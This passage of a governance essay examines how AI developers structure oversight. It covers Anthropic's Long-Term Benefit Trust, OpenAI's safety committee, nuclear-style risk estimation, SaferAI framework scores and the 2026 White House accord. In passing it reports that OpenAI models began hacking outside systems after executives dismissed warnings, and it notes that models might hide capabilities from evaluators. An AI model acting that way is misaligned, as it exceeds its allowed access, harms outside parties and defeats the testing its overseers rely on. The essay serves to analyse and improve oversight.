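The authors praise Anthropic's Trust as "highly commendable" because it has rights under company law. It has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors through a special class of stock, Class T. The Trust's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the original plan was for it to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. By November 2026 it could choose four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

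For years outsiders could not judge how secure this power was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic filed the trust agreement in October 2026 as part of its stock listing and announced on 20 November that the offering had closed (Anthropic, 2026).

The listing kept the Trust's power over a majority of board seats but gave the seven co-founders a special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose, however many shares Anthropic issues to the public. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the founders' share disappears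 once the entity that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date. This arrangement protects the Trust well against impatient investors but less well against management, since two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are the company's CEO and president.

The Trust's majority, four seats out of seven, is also less secure than it appears. One of the four is a "designated" seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on TechCrunch, if the Trust chooses someone for this seat, or removes the holder without alleging misconduct, the directors' nominating committee can refuse and let employees vote on the matter. The Trust can therefore fill only three seats without the agreement of either the committee or the employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that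 committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

The Trust also delayed filling a vacancy on the board, and an enforceable right to appoint a majority does not help if the trustees leave a seat empty. A director resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had still not replaced him in late October. At that point, directors it had chosen held only three of the six occupied seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the CEO could break a tie under the company's rules before the listing.

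The Trust has little direct say over individual releases. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. The directors and the Trust must both approve the company's risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk other developers' models already pose. This requirement comes from Anthropic's safety framework, not the Trust's shares, so it may be easier to change.

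The trustees, the company and the entity that holds the founders' share can go to court to enforce the trust agreement. Outside investors can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year. Few investors could meet that threshold at a company this large, so enforcement depends mainly on the trustees. In October 2026 the trustees were a global health leader, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one of the five seats was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Such a body may be enough for choosing directors, but it would need technical advice to judge a disputed risk report.

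### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has direct power over releases, which Anthropic's Trust mostly lacks. It is a committee of directors, not an ethics board, and belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes all directors of the commercial company. Stokel-Walker reports that under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

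The memorandum is a source of authority that Schuett, Reuel and Carlier did not discuss. It involves a public official, who may have more reason than a shareholder to object if OpenAI ignores the committee. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, which makes it harder for them to disregard profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

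By default, OpenAI's CEO or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group has assessed the risks. The committee has to intervene to stop a release, so the release goes ahead if the committee is badly informed or cannot agree. Anthropic's Trust can replace directors who repeatedly accept too much risk, but probably not in time to stop the release that worried it.

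### Ethics washing and duplication

A company engages in ethics washing if it overstates its commitment to ethics, for example by adopting principles without changing what it does. Critics have at least implicitly accused Meta's Oversight Board of this. They argue that it avoids controversial decisions, has not specified its approach to content moderation and measures its success poorly. An ethics board can worsen this problem if outsiders trust the company more just because the board exists. Giving the board enforceable powers makes the company's commitment more credible, since a company interested only in publicity has little reason to give up control over its directors. Outsiders still need to know the terms of those powers, and Anthropic kept its terms private for years.

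Schuett, Reuel and Carlier concede that other bodies already do everything ethics boards do. Most boards support, complement or duplicate existing work. Directors already oversee management, for example, and risk staff already review models. Even Anthropic's Trust performs a task that normally belongs to shareholders, although its trustees have different incentives. Schuett and colleagues argue that an extra safety net is worth some inefficiency when the stakes are high.

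This is reasonable if the ethics board would catch mistakes that other reviewers miss. If two reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if both rely on the same misleading report from management, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the second review adds almost nothing. It could even do harm if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there, as the parliamentary commission feared at British banks.

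The authors recognise the problem in a narrower case. They expect an audit commissioned by an ethics board to add little value, at a potentially high cost, if the company has already had the same thing audited. The same reasoning applies to the board as a whole. A second group of part-time advisers who read management's summaries would be a poor investment, even when the stakes are high. A board with its own sources inside the company and members whom management cannot remove is much easier to justify.

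## Nuclear and other industry benchmarks, and what AI companies have adopted

Auditors and directors can check a company's estimate of a risk only if someone has made one. Governance scholars have looked for estimation methods beyond banking, in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where mistakes can kill people outside the company.

### Borrowed ways of estimating risk

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They chose ten that apply to society as a whole and can handle unlikely but very severe events. They left out techniques for assessing the reliability of hardware or of people doing routine tasks, but thought these might become relevant later.

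The three techniques Koessler and Schuett recommended most strongly are simple. A taxonomy sorts risks into categories, so the company is less likely to overlook one. The Delphi technique collects forecasts from several experts, who can take part anonymously. A risk matrix combines the likelihood of each risk with its consequences, which helps managers decide what to deal with first. Koessler and Schuett expected risk professionals in other industries to find these techniques obvious. They also warned that the techniques would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI. Companies would still have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and have procedures to make sure the results affected decisions.

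*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, makes the more ambitious proposal that AI companies adopt the probabilistic risk assessment common in nuclear power and aviation. Engineers draw an event tree, which starts from something going wrong and follows the possible consequences, and a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works back to its causes. They can then estimate how likely each path is.

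Koessler and Schuett doubted that such trees would reveal much on their own, because an AI catastrophe may involve technical, economic and political events that affect one another. The trees seem better suited to analyzing how a criminal could use a model to write malware, where the steps are fairly clear, than how humans could gradually lose control.

Campos and colleagues want these estimates to be used to keep risk below a fixed limit, called a risk tolerance. The US aviation regulator limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit.

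A developer might accept at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model to cause $500 million in damage. If experts put the chance at 5% without safeguards, the safeguards have to cut it by at least four-fifths. If a stronger model raises the chance to 10%, they have to cut it by at least nine-tenths. A developer that cannot manage this should pause development. The 5% is hard to estimate, however, and Campos and colleagues admit that linking a model's capabilities to a probability of harm remains difficult. Wishful thinking can easily skew such an uncertain estimate, so it matters who makes it and what pressure they are under.

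### Independence from cost and schedule

A US federal regulation addresses this kind of pressure on quality assurance staff at nuclear plants, who check that work affecting safety has been done correctly. Criterion I of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, quoted in Nuclear Regulatory Commission training slides (NRC, 2009), requires that these staff have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that the solutions were carried out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

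These staff resemble a bank's second line more than its internal auditors, because they report to management rather than the board. But the rule is more specific than the three lines model about the purpose of their independence. For example, the people checking the welds must be able to hold up the work if a weld is unsafe, even if the plant manager has set a deadline.

Campos and colleagues do not cite this rule when they discuss governance, but their reasoning is similar. They want a CRO who does not make the risk decisions, because they expect senior managers without such a person to put deadlines and performance ahead of safety. They use nuclear power mainly for its methods of estimating risk, and for governance they rely more on finance and on the rules for listed companies.

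OpenAI may have had this problem in 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that executives had called for faster testing, according to company emails seen by the newspaper. If this is right, people at OpenAI noticed the danger, but executives gave their warnings less weight than the schedule. Another team of observers would not have helped much unless it could delay the work or take the matter to someone who could.

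### Where the nuclear analogy weakens

A nuclear inspector can check a weld against a written standard, but AI developers have no comparable standard for a safe model. Campos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that no one had demonstrated a process that could give strong guarantees about a large language model. Verifying that an AI company followed its testing procedure therefore doesn't show that the procedure is adequate.

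Older industries improved their procedures partly by learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives several reasons why AI companies may not be able to do the same. Some harms could be global or irreversible, and capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. Competition may also push companies to release models quickly. Models might also conceal their capabilities from evaluators, a problem that inspectors do not face with reactors.

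The timing of the risk differs too. An aircraft becomes dangerous to passengers when it starts flying, but a model could cause harm while the company is still training it. Campos and colleagues therefore want companies to do most of their risk work before the final training run. They add that this makes the work easier to protect from the pressure of a release date.

These differences weaken the case for copying nuclear methods more than they weaken the case for independent staff, because people who want to release a model can more easily interpret ambiguous evidence in their favour. Independence does not improve the tests, however. If a model hides a capability, an independent team running the same test will get the same false result.

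### Expert opinion in 2023

In April and May 2023, GovAI asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere for their views on 50 safety and governance practices, and 51 replied. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that 98% of respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, and 98% supported third-party audits of models.

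The list also included a CRO, an internal audit team and a board risk committee. At most about 13% of respondents can have opposed each of these, because none was among the five practices that met the most disagreement. Respondents were less sure about enterprise risk management, the company-wide process that a central risk team usually runs. About a quarter answered "I don't know", the highest share for any practice, and another 12% neither agreed nor disagreed. Many people in AI safety were probably unfamiliar with this function, though any large bank would have it.

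The survey shows what a selected group of experts thought in 2023. They could agree with every practice without ranking them or saying how long a delay they would accept. Respondents from AI companies were more favourable on average than those from universities, scoring 1.54 compared with 1.16 on a scale from -2 to 2. But employees who approve of a practice in an anonymous survey may not be the ones who decide whether their company adopts it.

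### What companies have put in writing

Two years later, the companies' documents contained much less than the experts had endorsed. In a study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria based on the proposals of Campos and colleagues. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

| Area | Median score | Score for a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion |
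|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance had the largest gap between the typical company and the best available practice. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, companies have less excuse for a low score on governance than on risk analysis. Most could improve a great deal by adopting commitments a competitor has already made.

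Companies scored particularly poorly on independent roles. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit.

Anthropic earned its high score with its Responsible Scaling Officer, but it is unclear which line this officer belongs to. The officer oversees the company's safety framework and challenges other people's risk assessments, which would be second-line work. But the officer and the CEO also normally approve release plans, and Campos and colleagues say a CRO should not make such decisions. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer, the kind of executive Schuett places at the top of the first line.

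One advantage of Anthropic's arrangement is that an officer who has to approve a release is harder to ignore than one who can only advise against it. But approving a release makes the officer partly responsible for the risk, so someone else has to challenge the decision.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' published commitments rather than their conduct. A large company may have an internal audit department and still score zero because its framework doesn't mention it, and a company with a good score may not keep its commitments. The scores also involve judgement, and the benchmark came from SaferAI itself, so a company that manages risk in some other sensible way could score badly.

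The wording of a framework matters more once the law refers to it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. The penalty could make companies' promises more credible, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

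Companies have continued to revise these documents. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) has a section on oversight and reporting channels, so the company's 2025 score may be out of date.

### The EU code and the White House accord

Two documents now set out risk roles for several companies at once. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who is responsible for the most serious risks from their models. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the second document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), which dates from 29 September 2026. It consists of four "layers of controls and audits".

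| Role in the three lines model | EU code, Commitment 8 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management | An independent board committee receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems |
| First line | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers below them, own the risks | The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment |
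| Second line | An executive such as a CRO, who does not run research or product development, supports and monitors the work | An internal team checks that the controls work and ensures that the company fixes problems |
| Third line | Someone such as a chief audit executive gives assurance to the board, with the support of internal audit or an equivalent | Possibly the same internal team |
| External assurance providers | Give further assurance where appropriate | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work |

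Commitment 8 follows the three lines model closely. A company may divide the work differently, but regulators will presume the arrangement in the table is adequate. Under that arrangement, an executive who led research could not also hold the second-line role, which would avoid the kind of overlap Anthropic created in 2024.

Signatories also promise to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The code lists incentives and independence that allow staff to assess risks without bias as one sign of such a culture. This is the closest it comes to the nuclear rule, but it is only an example and does not mention cost or schedule.

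Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the paper on ethics boards, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI had a direct opportunity to shape the code as vice-chairs of its working group on internal risk management and governance. We cannot tell from their positions who proposed which wording. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

The accord is less clear about the internal team. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the board committee is to receive reports from both internal and external auditors, which suggests the team is meant to be an internal audit function. But the team must also make sure the company fixes problems. If it directs the repairs, it will later audit its own work, which the Institute of Internal Auditors would not allow. The team can report to the board committee, but none of the four layers protects its members from dismissal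 by management.

The accord requires more outside checking than Commitment 8, because every signatory has to engage an external auditor or evaluator. However, it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Donald Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories acknowledged that turning these steps into law might eventually make sense, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start".

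The accord resembles the GovAI proposals, but this is not evidence that the scholars influenced it. The drafters could have borrowed the idea of outside auditors and audit committees from listed US companies, which already have both.

### Promises and completed steps

The accord contained no deadlines. The government task force responsible for it adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), but the charter changed nothing inside the companies. The task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and the White House announced dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments.

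| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors how safe its models are | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

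The last commitment is the weakest, because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The announcement also describes an internal team that monitors model safety, whereas the accord called for a team that checks whether such monitoring works. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by renaming an existing safety team of first-line engineers who watch for dangerous behaviour, which would leave nobody inside the company checking that team's work.

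None of the deadlines had passed by early December. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so even a company that hires its auditor on time will have completed only a first step.
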